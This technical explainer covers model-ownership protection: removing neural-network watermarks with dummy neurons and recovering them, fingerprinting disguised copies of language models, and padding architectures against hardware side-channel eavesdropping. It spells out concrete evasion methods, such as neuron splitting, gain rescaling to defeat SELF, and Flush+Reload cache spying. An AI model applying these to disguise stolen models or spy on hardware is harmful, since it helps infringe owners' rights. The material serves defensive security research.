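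The attacker needs a complete copy of the model and knowledge of how it computes, but no data, training or information about the watermark. Generating the neurons takes only random numbers and a few arithmetic operations. Yan and colleagues contrast this with earlier removal methods, such as pruning, fine-tuning or training a substitute model, which reduce accuracy or need data and computing power. However, the widened model takes more computation to run. If every layer becomes 5% wider, a matrix between two widened layers has about 10% more weights, and if every layer becomes 50% wider, it has more than twice as many.

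### Nine watermarks, one attack

Eight of the nine verification programs could not run on the widened networks because the layers no longer had the expected size. The ninth, Greedy Residuals, extracts a fixed number of values whatever the size of the layer, but the attack corrupted those values. The accuracy of the models did not change. For example, a classifier with Uchida's watermark had 91.55% accuracy before and after the attack.

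A crashing program gives a copier little protection, since the owner can fix it. Yan and colleagues therefore added a step that deletes the neurons with the smallest average weights until each layer has its expected size, but this did not recover most of the messages. They rescaled the error rates so that a watermark counts as removed at 50%, and most schemes passed that point with fewer than 5% dummy neurons. In DeepIPR, adding 50% dummy neurons turned the phrase "this is my signature" into unreadable characters.

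Whether all nine schemes failed depends on what counts as failure. The results for Lottery are inconsistent. Yan and colleagues write that it stays robust once the size problem is fixed, but they report an error rate above 50% for it in a later test in the same paper.

They also report that the attack defeats DeepJudge, which compares the internal outputs of two models and treats small distances between them as a sign of copying. With the extra trimming step, NeuronZero and NeuronClique pushed all four internal distances above their thresholds, but NeuronSplit did not. One of its distances was 0.03 against a threshold of 1.79, so DeepJudge would still have flagged the split model as a copy.

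### Merging the copies again

A verifier who knows about the attack can undo most of it. Yan and colleagues give a procedure that goes through the hidden layers from first to last:

1. Rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, as in the canonical form.
2. Merge neurons that now have the same incoming weights, adding their outgoing weights.
3. Delete neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.

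In the example, the split copies have incoming lengths 5 and 15, so their outgoing weights become 2.5 and 7.5. Merging them gives 10, the original neuron's outgoing weight in canonical form. The pair with +7 and −7 merges into a neuron with outgoing weight zero, which step 3 deletes. Starting with the first layer matters because merging two first-layer copies adds the weights the attacker divided. The 0.5 and 1.5 sum to 2 again, as do the 3 and −1, which reveals the copies in the second layer.

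The borders of enlarged filters also become zero after merging, so the verifier can cut them off. If the original network had redundant neurons, merging removes those too and leaves the layer too narrow. Adding zero neurons restores the width but not the original weights.

In theory, such a procedure can remove the disguise completely. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. If two networks of the same width compute the same function, merging redundant neurons, fixing signs and sorting the neurons gives both networks identical weights.

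The nine watermarks were still unreadable after Yan and colleagues removed all the dummy neurons, with rescaled error rates between 51.8% and 62.4%. The merged network has the right function and shape, but the programs look for the message in the original order and scale. Yan and colleagues expected that a verifier with the original model could restore both by comparing the weights, but they didn't test this.

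### The claim of full recovery

In March 2026, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, reported complete recovery with a method called CANON. It finds copies by their behaviour and works on networks with shortcuts and parallel branches:

1. Trace the network and record which later layers use each layer's output.
2. Run a set of probe inputs and record, for each neuron and each probe, whether the neuron is on and how strong its average output is.
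3. Group neurons that are on for exactly the same probes. Within each group, keep together only neurons whose outputs have a constant ratio.
4. Multiply each neuron's outgoing weights by its ratio to one representative neuron and add them up. If the sum is close to zero in every layer that uses the group, delete the group. Otherwise, keep the representative with the summed weights.
5. Adjust all the layers that use the output, and keep the same neuron order on both sides of every shortcut addition.

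The rescaled split copy in the example always outputs 3 times as much as the other copy, so the sum in step 4 is $0.5 + 3 \cdot 0.5 = 2$, the original outgoing weight.

Jiang and colleagues tested the same nine schemes on the image classifiers ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet, using MNIST's handwritten digits. They repeated the ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacks enlarged each layer by 20% or 50% (up to 100% on CIFAR-100) with zero, cancelling or split neurons, or a mixture of them. They also reordered channels and rescaled them by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. The repair usually took around ten seconds, did not change accuracy, and deleted nothing from undisguised models.

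In the main result, the share of correctly read bits rose from about chance to its original value, 100% in most cases, for every model and scheme. This result depends on the owner's original model, because CANON matches each repaired neuron to the closest neuron in the original, allowing for order and scale. If all the neurons in the watermarked layers match, Jiang and colleagues treat the repaired weights as equivalent to the original ones and count the watermark as recovered. They also ran the verification programs directly on the repaired weights, without aligning them to the original. The table gives the percentage of correct bits for ResNet-18 on MNIST with 20% added neurons. In the last two columns, the attacker did not deliberately reorder or rescale anything.

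| Scheme | Original | Split attack | Repaired | Repaired, simpler split attack | Repaired, simpler cancelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 100 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 100 |
| RIGA | 97.7 | 45.3 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| IPR-GAN | 100 | 56.3 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Greedy Residuals | 100 | 46.1 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 50.8 |
| Lottery | 100 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 50.8 |
| DeepSigns | 100 | 55.5 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 100 |
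| IPR-IC | 100 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 93.0 |
| DeepIPR | 100 | 40.6 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 100 |
| Passport-Aware | 100 | 56.3 | 53.9 | 58.7 | 100 |

Eight of the nine watermarks stayed close to chance when read directly after the repair. Their rates were between 33% and 66% across all the tests with reordering and rescaling. The ninth, RIGA, was readable in all but one test, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. They attribute the low rates mainly to the attacker's reordering and rescaling, and the results in the last column support this for most schemes. But after the split attack, the rates stayed low even without those steps. They note that merging copies can itself change the order of the neurons.

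CANON can remove the dummy neurons without the original model, but most of the watermarks still can't be read without it. Jiang and colleagues consider it realistic that the verifier has the original, whereas Yan and colleagues describe verification without it as common. An owner will normally have kept a copy, but an independent verifier has to get it from the owner.

When the original model is available, the match between its weights and the suspect model's is already stronger evidence of copying than a short watermark message. In a test on ResNet-18, the largest difference between matched neurons rounded to zero at four decimal places, which would be very unlikely for two separately trained models. The match doesn't show who copied whom, but a watermark can help show this, provided only the real owner could have embedded it.

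Another solution is a watermark that does not depend on the original order. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) describes specially generated inputs that reveal each neuron's original position through its activations, so a verifier can restore the order before reading the message. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) places the message in frequency components of the filters that keep their information after reordering or rescaling. Its tests with the image classifier AlexNet on four datasets detected the watermark 100% of the time after random reordering. Those tests added no filters, so a verifier would probably still have to remove dummy filters first.

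### Getting around the repair

Both repairs work only if the attacker added exact copies. An attacker who accepts small changes in the output can make the copies slightly different. If one of the cancelling neurons outputs 12 and the other 12.12, the next layer receives $84 - 84.84 = -0.84$ instead of 0. The error is smaller for split neurons. If they output 12 and 12.12 and have weights 0.5 and 1.5, they contribute 24.18 instead of 24.

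Differences of 1% wouldn't hide the copies from someone who measures distances between weights, but they could disrupt CANON, because its first grouping requires neurons to have matching on/off patterns across every probe. If two copies have a 1% chance of disagreeing on each probe, independently, they have a 37% chance of agreeing on all 100 probes in a set of that size. A verifier can allow a few disagreements, but this raises the risk of merging two real neurons.

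Merging near-copies optimally is hard in general. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether small changes to the weights could reduce a tanh network to a given number of neurons, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A simple method puts each neuron into the first group whose first member is close enough, but the number of groups can depend on the order in which neurons are processed. With values 0, 1 and 2 and an allowed distance of 1, starting from 1 gives one group and starting from 0 gives two. This difficulty is unlikely to protect a copier much, because the theorem concerns the worst case and a verifier does not need the smallest possible network.

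Fine-tuning also separates the copies. The training update to a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, at least when it feeds a single neuron. Copies with outgoing weights of +7 and −7 therefore move in opposite directions, and a copy with 1.5 moves three times as far as one with 0.5. After one step they are no longer exact copies, although light fine-tuning leaves them close. Fine-tuning requires data and some computing power, but many copiers would fine-tune the model anyway. Jiang and colleagues did not test noise, fine-tuning or enlarged filters.

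Even an attacker who keeps the function exactly the same has other options. For every $x$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(5-x) = 4.$$

An attacker can add these four neurons and subtract 4 from the next layer's bias. None of them has zero weights, and no two have outputs in a constant ratio, so neither repair as described would merge them. A verifier could find them by also looking for neurons with opposite incoming weights and biases. The first pair reduces to $x - 1$ and the second to $-(x - 5)$, which add up to 4. Farrugia-Roberts's procedures already merge opposite neurons in tanh networks, where this is easier because changing the sign of tanh's input only changes the sign of its output.

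A single neuron can also be a dummy if no valid input switches it on. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, ReLU$(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ is always zero, so its outgoing weights can be anything. Computing the largest possible value of $x_1 + x_2 - 3$ exposes this neuron, but such checks are less precise in deeper layers. The neuron would also stay off during probing, but so might a real neuron that responds only to rare images.

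CANON also has not been shown to work on language models. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, and they treat attention layers, and the layer normalisation that usually accompanies them, as layers that its corrections cannot pass through.

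## Copied language models with permuted or rotated weights

Developers publish the weights of many language models, so someone can copy a model, disguise its weights and present it as new. A copy's answers sometimes reveal its origin. In 2024, answers to questions about rare oracle bone inscriptions helped link a model called Llama3-V to an earlier one, MiniCPM. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, mention this case but warn that unrelated language models also give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. The weights are better evidence if an investigator can recognize them despite the disguise.

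### What a copier can rewrite

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, its hidden state, which often has several thousand entries. The embedding matrix $E$ has one row per token in the vocabulary and supplies the initial vectors. Each layer then adds the outputs of two modules to the hidden state. One is a feed-forward network with a single layer of hidden neurons. The other is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. With the hidden states as the rows of $H$, one attention head computes

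$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(HW_Q)(HW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)HW_VW_O.$$

The rows of $HW_Q$ are called queries, and the rows of $HW_K$ are called keys. Softmax turns the dot products of queries and keys into proportions, which determine how much each token takes from every other token. A layer has many heads and adds up their outputs.

A copier can make several changes without affecting the output:

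- Reorder the entries of the hidden state. All layers add to the same vector, so the new order has to be the same throughout the model, from the embedding matrix to the final output matrix.
- Reorder the feed-forward neurons, separately in each layer.
- Reorder whole attention heads. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so a query head can't move to a different group.
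- Replace $W_Q$ by $W_QA$ and $W_K$ by $W_KA^{-\top}$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $A^{-\top}$ is its inverse, transposed. Each head can have its own $A$, which cancels in the product: $W_QA(W_KA^{-\top})^\top = W_QAA^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top$.
- Replace $W_V$ by $W_VC$ and $W_O$ by $C^{-1}W_O$, for the same reason.

All five transformations leave the model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) tested two of them on the language model OPT-1.3B with a ten-token input. Reordering the hidden state changed the output scores by at most 0.00008, and applying random matrices $A$ changed them by at most 0.0007.

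### Normalisation and position encoding

A transformer normalises the hidden state before each module. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. An orthogonal matrix $U$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. A copier can therefore rotate the whole hidden state instead of just reordering it, which mixes every entry with every other. Zhang and Goldstein prove that RMSNorm allows no other linear changes of this kind, apart from an overall scaling factor.

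RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned factor called a gain. The copier has to move these gains into the next weight matrices before rotating. Older models such as OPT use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. Reordering the entries doesn't change this average, but most rotations do, so a copier who wants to rotate would first have to build the subtraction into the weights.

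Rotary position encoding restricts which matrices $A$ the copier can use. Many models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use this encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A general $A$ no longer cancels, because the rotation comes between $A$ and its inverse. The copier can still rotate a query pair and the matching key pair by the same angle, and multiply one by a factor while dividing the other by it. Random matrices worked on OPT because it has no rotary encoding, but they would break a Llama model.

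Some models also normalise the queries and keys. Zhang and Goldstein conclude that this leaves only sign flips and one scaling factor. Flipping the sign of only one entry of a pair reverses the pair's rotation, so the copier has to flip both entries or correct the sign in the gains of the query and key normalisation. Neither restriction affects the value and output matrices, so $C$ can still be any invertible matrix.

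### Numbers that survive the disguise

One way to recognise a disguised copy is to compute numbers that the disguise can't change. SELF does this with two products of the query and key matrices:

$$X_\sigma = W_QW_K^\top, \qquad X_\lambda = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

If the copier reorders the hidden state with a permutation matrix $P$ and also applies $A$, $X_\sigma$ becomes $PX_\sigma P^\top$ and $X_\lambda$ becomes $A^\top X_\lambda A^{-\top}$. This leaves the singular values of $X_\sigma$ unchanged, which are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. It also leaves the eigenvalues of $X_\lambda$ unchanged, which are the factors by which it multiplies vectors whose direction it preserves. The same is true if $P$ is a rotation.

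Suppose a head has a two-entry hidden state and one-entry queries and keys, with $W_Q = (3, 4)^\top$ and $W_K = (1, 2)^\top$. Then $X_\lambda$ is the single number $3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2 = 11$, and the only nonzero singular value of $X_\sigma$ is the product of the two vectors' lengths, $5\sqrt5 \approx 11.2$. Swapping the entries within each vector, multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 gives $(40, 30)^\top$ and $(0.2, 0.1)^\top$, but the eigenvalue is still $8 + 3 = 11$ and the singular value is still about 11.2.

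For a real model, SELF takes the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers. It scales each list to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between the two models' values. A total below 24 counts as evidence of copying. In the tests on OPT-1.3B, the disguised copies were at most 0.026 from the original, although their weights had changed completely.

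The distances between Llama2-7B and its known descendants ranged from 0.02 for a compressed version to 23.3 for a heavily pruned one. The closest of ten unrelated models was at 34.5, above the threshold of 24, so there were no false positives. Zhang, Xu and Zheng also report 99.6% accuracy on LeaFBench, a benchmark with 65 models from seven families. This score is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the threshold partly for giving the best accuracy on LeaFBench, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%.

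### Reconstructing the transformation

Zhang and Goldstein instead try to recover the transformation itself. Their method, MDIR, needs only the two weight files:

1. Take the embedding matrices $E$ and $E'$ of the original and the suspect model, and keep only the tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Find the orthogonal matrix $\tilde U$ that best turns $E$ into $E'$.
3. Find the permutation $P$ closest to $\tilde U$.
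4. Calculate how likely such a close match would be for unrelated models.
5. Use the result to align the other weight matrices, and repeat the comparison on them.

Step 2 minimises $\|E' - EX^\top\|^2$, the sum of squared differences, over all orthogonal matrices $X$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|E'\|^2 + \|E\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(MX^\top), \qquad M = E'^\top E,$$

where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $X$, so the best $X$ makes the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes $M$ as $RSV^\top$, with $R$ and $V$ orthogonal and the singular values on the diagonal of $S$. The trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values, and $X = RV^\top$ reaches that limit. This matrix is the orthogonal part of the polar decomposition of $M$, which splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection and a stretch.

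For example, let two tokens have embeddings (3, 1) and (0, 2), and let the copier swap the entries to get (1, 3) and (2, 0). Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 5\\ 9 & 3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde U = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and $\tilde U$ is exactly the swap.

After further training, $\tilde U$ is only roughly a permutation. Step 3 therefore chooses one entry from each row and column of $\tilde U$ to maximize their sum $c$, which is the linear assignment problem again. For an exact permuted copy with $n$ entries in the hidden state, every chosen entry is 1 and $c = n$.

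Step 4 assumes that for unrelated models, $\tilde U$ is equally likely to be any orthogonal matrix. For one fixed choice of entries, large deviation theory, which estimates the probabilities of very rare events, then gives a chance of roughly $e^{-c^2/2}$ that the sum reaches $c$. Since step 3 picks the best of $n!$ choices, Zhang and Goldstein multiply by that number:

$$p \lesssim n!\,e^{-c^2/2}.$$

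With $n = 896$, the factor $n!$ is about $10^{2258}$, so $c$ has to exceed about 102 for the result to be meaningful. Beyond that, $p$ falls extremely fast. In one experiment $c$ was 325.9, so $p$ was about $10^{-20{,}800}$.

Such a number shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula is an approximation for large $n$, and Zhang and Goldstein prove its underlying assumption only for an embedding matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, which a trained model doesn't have. To check the formula, they trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Only models that shared a starting point matched significantly, even though they had learned from different data. Training on the same data from different starting points didn't produce a significant match. A match can therefore mean that two developers used the same random seed, without either copying trained weights.

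If the copier has rotated the hidden state, no permutation comes close to $\tilde U$ and step 4 finds nothing. Zhang and Goldstein then use $\tilde U$ itself as the estimated rotation and test whether it also aligns the matrices inside the layers. They report no experiment with a deliberately rotated copy. Rotation preserves the inner products between token embeddings, so a simpler check would be to compare those directly. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so even unrelated models may have similar inner products, and an investigator would need to include some unrelated models in the comparison.

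MDIR classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly, and any threshold for $p$ between 0.001 and $10^{-125{,}105}$ would have given the same result. However, Zhang and Goldstein note that none of the models in the benchmark has transformed attention matrices. The perfect score is evidence that MDIR recognises descendants, but it is little evidence of how well MDIR handles models that someone is determined to disguise.

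### Permutation tests and false positives

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on permuted copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two come from an earlier system called HuRef. One compares the weights position by position, and the other compares products of weights that permutation doesn't change. The table gives their average similarity scores over three random permutations. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match.

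| Permutation | Direct comparison, Qwen | Direct comparison, Llama | Invariant products, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Attention | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Hidden state | 0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The other four methods run both models on the same texts and compare what happens inside the models. Their scores all stayed above 0.99. The comparison of methods doesn't include SELF or MDIR.

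A method that calls every pair of models related would also resist permutation, so Tang and colleagues tested whether methods could reject unrelated models. They compared 14 source models with 56 candidates, including 672 unrelated pairs. Both HuRef methods rejected all the unrelated pairs they could test, but missed 6 to 8% of the related ones. Three of the methods that run the models wrongly judged most unrelated pairs to be related: REEF did so for all of them, CREF for 98% and AttnDiff for 71%.

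Part of the problem is the similarity measure these three methods use. For 200 texts and vectors of 8,192 random numbers, two unrelated sets had a similarity of 0.976. A known correction reduced this to 0.001, but unrelated trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with it, probably because models that learn from similar text develop similar internal representations. The threshold of 0.5 also seems too low for AttnDiff, since its scores averaged 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated pairs.

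Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how far each layer moves the hidden state, not the direction. Permuting or rotating the weights doesn't change these distances. TrFP classified all the pairs correctly.

To compare two models, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, run ten texts through both and extract from each 64 groups of neurons that become active together. They then correlate the groups' activity between the models and use the highest of the 4,096 correlations as the score. Permuted copies of three models scored at least 0.997, and copies that were also rescaled scored at least 0.983. Two models that share Llama 2's architecture but were trained separately scored only 0.30 and 0.21 against Llama 2.

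Taking the highest of so many correlations makes a high score by chance more likely, and Liu and colleagues don't calculate how high that score would be. They also count models of different sizes from the same series as related. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.54, slightly more than the 0.50 between Llama 2 and a version of itself with half its parameters removed. A score in this range is therefore ambiguous evidence of copied weights, since similar training data might also produce it.

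Another weakness of methods that depend on input texts is that a dishonest accuser can choose the texts. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for inputs that would make HuRef's invariant products similar for Llama2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B. Over 100 rounds of random changes and selection, the similarity rose from 28% to 95%. SELF isn't vulnerable to this attack because it uses no inputs.

### Continued training, changed sizes and merged models

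Further training can hide a copy even without a disguise. CodeLlama-7B started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. In Tang and colleagues' tests, its similarity to Llama 2 was 0.53 by direct comparison and only 0.02 by HuRef's invariant products. SELF measured a distance of 12.7, well below the threshold, and TrFP gave a score of 0.999. So an invariant that no permutation changes can still fail to identify a copy after ordinary training. The results also depend on the implementation. For the fine-tuned model WizardMath, Tang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9996 by direct comparison, whereas Zhang, Xu and Zheng reprint a value of 0.025 from an earlier paper.

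Pruning changes the size of the matrices, so they can no longer be compared position by position. SELF only narrowly recognised a version of Llama 2 pruned from 7 to 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 23.3 against a threshold of 24, where lower scores mean a closer match to the original. After more training, the same model scored 16.8.

MDIR can identify which layers somebody removed or added. It traced the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B to particular layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24. It can also match a model to its source after somebody replaces the vocabulary. Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained new ones for a different set of tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens of training the match was not yet significant, but after 3.3 billion, $p$ was $10^{-4750}$. The new embeddings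 had to adapt to the old layers, which still used the original order of the hidden state.

A merged model's weights are weighted averages of several other models' weights. SELF linked one such model, EvoLLM-jp-7B, to each of its three parents, at distances of 2.1 to 2.2. But all three parents are fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, so their weights were already similar, and the test doesn't show that SELF can tell which models went into a merge. SELF missed dot-v2.7, which contains only a small share of TinyLlama's weights. MDIR can't yet work out family trees, because it doesn't determine which two of three related models are closest.

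### Disguises that change the function slightly

A copier who accepts a small loss of quality can add noise to the weights. MDIR tolerates far more noise than the model does. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings to Llama-3.2-3B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would give, but MDIR's $c$ was still 99% of its maximum.

A more serious attack is to train the copied model to evade the detector. Zhang, Xu and Zheng trained Llama2-7B to move away from its own SELF fingerprint, but the distance stayed below 17 even when the model had become practically useless. Tang and colleagues attacked TrFP in a similar way. The similarity fell close to −1 on the attacker's own texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret texts, so TrFP's resistance to this attack depends on keeping those texts secret. Both teams attacked their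 own methods, and a more inventive attacker might do better.

At least for SELF, a copier can evade the fingerprint without changing the model's function. One way is to multiply the gain of one hidden-state entry in a normalisation layer by 10 and divide the weights that read this entry by 10. In the example with $W_Q = (3, 4)^\top$ and $W_K = (1, 2)^\top$, doing this to the first entry gives $(0.3, 4)^\top$ and $(0.1, 2)^\top$. The queries and keys stay the same, but the eigenvalue falls from 11 to 8.03. With a different factor for every entry, the copier could distort the whole list of singular values and eigenvalues. Zhang, Xu and Zheng did not test this. An investigator can easily undo the change by multiplying the gains back into the weights before computing the fingerprint.

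A copier could also insert a new first layer whose output matrices are all zero. This layer would not change the hidden state, but SELF compares layers by position, so it would compare each of the first eight with the wrong layer. MDIR compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which should avoid the problem. An investigator using SELF could look for layers that do nothing and delete them, though a copier could make the inserted layers' outputs very small instead of zero.

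## Extra layers and channels against hardware eavesdropping

Architecture padding inserts layers that do nothing, so that an eavesdropper who only observes the hardware reconstructs the wrong network. The eavesdropper can't see the weights, so an inserted layer looks like any other layer of the same size. An investigator who has a copy of the model's file can find a layer full of zeros and delete it.

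### What the hardware reveals

To run a layer, a chip reads inputs and weights from memory, does the arithmetic and writes the outputs back. How much data it moves and how long it takes depend on the layer's type and size. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3×3 filters has 64 · 128 · 9 = 73,728 weights to read, whereas a pooling layer, which averages neighbouring values or picks the largest, has none. Encryption hides the values but not the pattern of reads and writes. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs a network's architecture from memory accesses even when all the data in memory are encrypted.

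Cache use gives away the layers in a different way. Programs on the same machine share the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data and code. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, exploited this with a technique called Flush+Reload:

1. Find the code that runs each kind of layer in a machine-learning library that attacker and victim share.
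2. Remove this code from the cache.
3. Wait briefly while the victim's model runs.
4. Load the code again and measure how long it takes. A fast load means that the victim has just used that kind of layer.

Repeating these steps reveals the order of the layers. The attack counted the 173 operations of the image classifier ResNet50 from a single run, with two or three errors on average. The attacker needs a program on the victim's machine, but no special privileges and no access to the model's answers.

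Memory traffic and timing are harder to interpret, so attackers train a neural network to do it. In DeepSniffer, a 2020 attack by Hu and colleagues, the attacker runs many random networks on the same kind of GPU and records a trace of each network's operations, with their duration and memory traffic. The attacker knows the layers of these networks, so they can use the traces to train an LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences step by step, to predict a network's layers from its trace. The attacker then applies the LSTM to the victim's trace and works out the layer sizes from how much data each layer reads and writes.

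### Extra layers, split paths and decoys

Adding random noise to the memory traffic does little against such a predictor. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) report in *NeuroUnlock* that noise of up to 30% raised DeepSniffer's error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16. Oblivious RAM, which hides the pattern of memory accesses, is much stronger, but makes a program run about ten times slower.

Hong and colleagues proposed cheaper defences in 2018. One was to insert extra layers at random places. Another was to unravel residual blocks, which add their input to their output. Two such blocks in a row compute $y = x + F_1(x)$ and then $z = y + F_2(y)$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

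$$z = x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big).$$

The result is the same, but $F_1$ now appears on two separate paths, which the computer can run in random order. Unravelling 3 of ResNet50's 16 blocks raised the attacker's errors from about 3 to about 28 and the running time from 17.9 to 24.0 seconds. This is a large slowdown for a disguise that leaves most of the 173 operations readable.

Running a tiny decoy network alongside the real one worked far better. It caused between 1,283 and 2,211 errors and made the model 33 to 47% slower. Flush+Reload shows that some program used a piece of code, but not which program, so an observer who can tell the programs apart would probably be less confused.

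### NeurObfuscator's six operations

Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, turned padding into an automatic tool. It rewrites a network with six operations:

- Layer widening duplicates some of a layer's channels.
- Layer branching splits a layer into two or four smaller ones. Each can compute part of the output, or process part of the input and have its result added to the others.
- Dummy addition adds a matrix of zeros to a layer's output. The compiler, which translates the network into GPU code, often merges this step with the layer itself, so the layer appears to access more memory.
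- Layer deepening inserts an identity layer, whose output equals its input.
- Layer skipping sends the signal through an extra layer with zero weights and adds the result, which is zero, to the original signal.
- Kernel widening enlarges a layer's filters with a border of zeros.

Widening replaces a channel with two copies, each with half the original's outgoing weight, so the next layer receives the same total and the network's function is unchanged. The split neurons added to erase watermarks preserve the function in the same way.

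An identity layer has to work together with the activation that follows it. For a linear layer, the new weight matrix is the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

If $z = (-3, 2)$, the first ReLU gives (0, 2), and the identity layer and second ReLU leave this unchanged because it has no negative numbers. This doesn't work with sigmoid, because applying sigmoid twice gives a different result from applying it once. The new layer also has to come before batch normalisation, which rescales values and can make them negative again. In a convolutional identity layer, each channel's filter has a 1 at its centre for the same channel and zeros everywhere else.

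NeurObfuscator can also stop the compiler from merging certain steps and change how the GPU divides a multiplication into blocks. These two changes affect only how the GPU carries out the calculation.

### Searching within a time budget

Padding every layer would be too slow. In Li and colleagues' measurements, splitting a layer in two increased its running time by 21 to 27%, inserting an identity layer increased it by 39 to 89%, and inserting a zero layer increased it by 70 to 130%. NeurObfuscator therefore searches for a few changes that confuse an attacker as much as possible within a time budget.

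It measures confusion by the layer error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the predicted layer sequence into the true one, divided by the number of true layers. If the true sequence is convolution, pooling, convolution, linear, and the predictor outputs an extra convolution, the rate is 1/4. The rate can exceed 1 because a predicted sequence can be much longer than the true one.

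To calculate this rate, Li and colleagues built their own attackers from LSTM predictors like DeepSniffer's, which they trained on random networks. With timing, memory and cache measurements, the predictors' error rate on undisguised networks was at most 0.013. With timing alone, it was between 0.08 and 0.13 for small images and between 0.18 and 0.30 for larger ones. These tests used exact measurements from NVIDIA's profiling software, so a real eavesdropper would probably make more mistakes.

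The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 16 random combinations of changes and gives each a score,

$$R = \frac{\text{average layer error rate}}{\epsilon + \left(\dfrac{T - (1+B)\,T^*}{T^*}\right)^2},$$

where $T^*$ is the original running time, $T$ is the disguised network's running time, $B$ is the budget (0.02 for 2%) and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score requires many prediction errors and a running time close to the budget. The algorithm keeps the better half, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this for about 20 generations.

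With a 2% budget, the error rate for the image classifier ResNet-18 reached 2.44, equivalent to 44 edits. A separate search disguised the size of a single layer, making it take 2% longer to run, and the attacker estimated 207 input and 93 output channels instead of the true 64 and 128. Adding branches and blocking the compiler's merges did the most to hide the layer sequence, while changing how the GPU divided work did the most to hide the layer sizes.

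The main weakness of these results is that the predictors were trained only on undisguised networks. The score measures how well a disguise confuses an attacker who doesn't know about NeurObfuscator, but the tool is public, so an attacker can study it.

### Learning to undo the padding

Ahmadi and colleagues did this in 2022 with an attack called NeuroUnlock, which treats the disguise as a language to translate. The attacker generates random networks, disguises them with NeurObfuscator, runs them and uses a trace predictor to read their layer sequences. This yields pairs of disguised and original sequences.

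A sequence-to-sequence model, the kind of neural network used for machine translation, learns from these pairs. Each layer is written as a word such as "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1", which gives its type, input channels, output channels, filter size, stride and padding. One part of the model reads the disguised sequence and another writes the original. The model can learn regularities in how the tool rewrites networks, such as that two half-width convolutions whose outputs are joined probably came from one full-width convolution.

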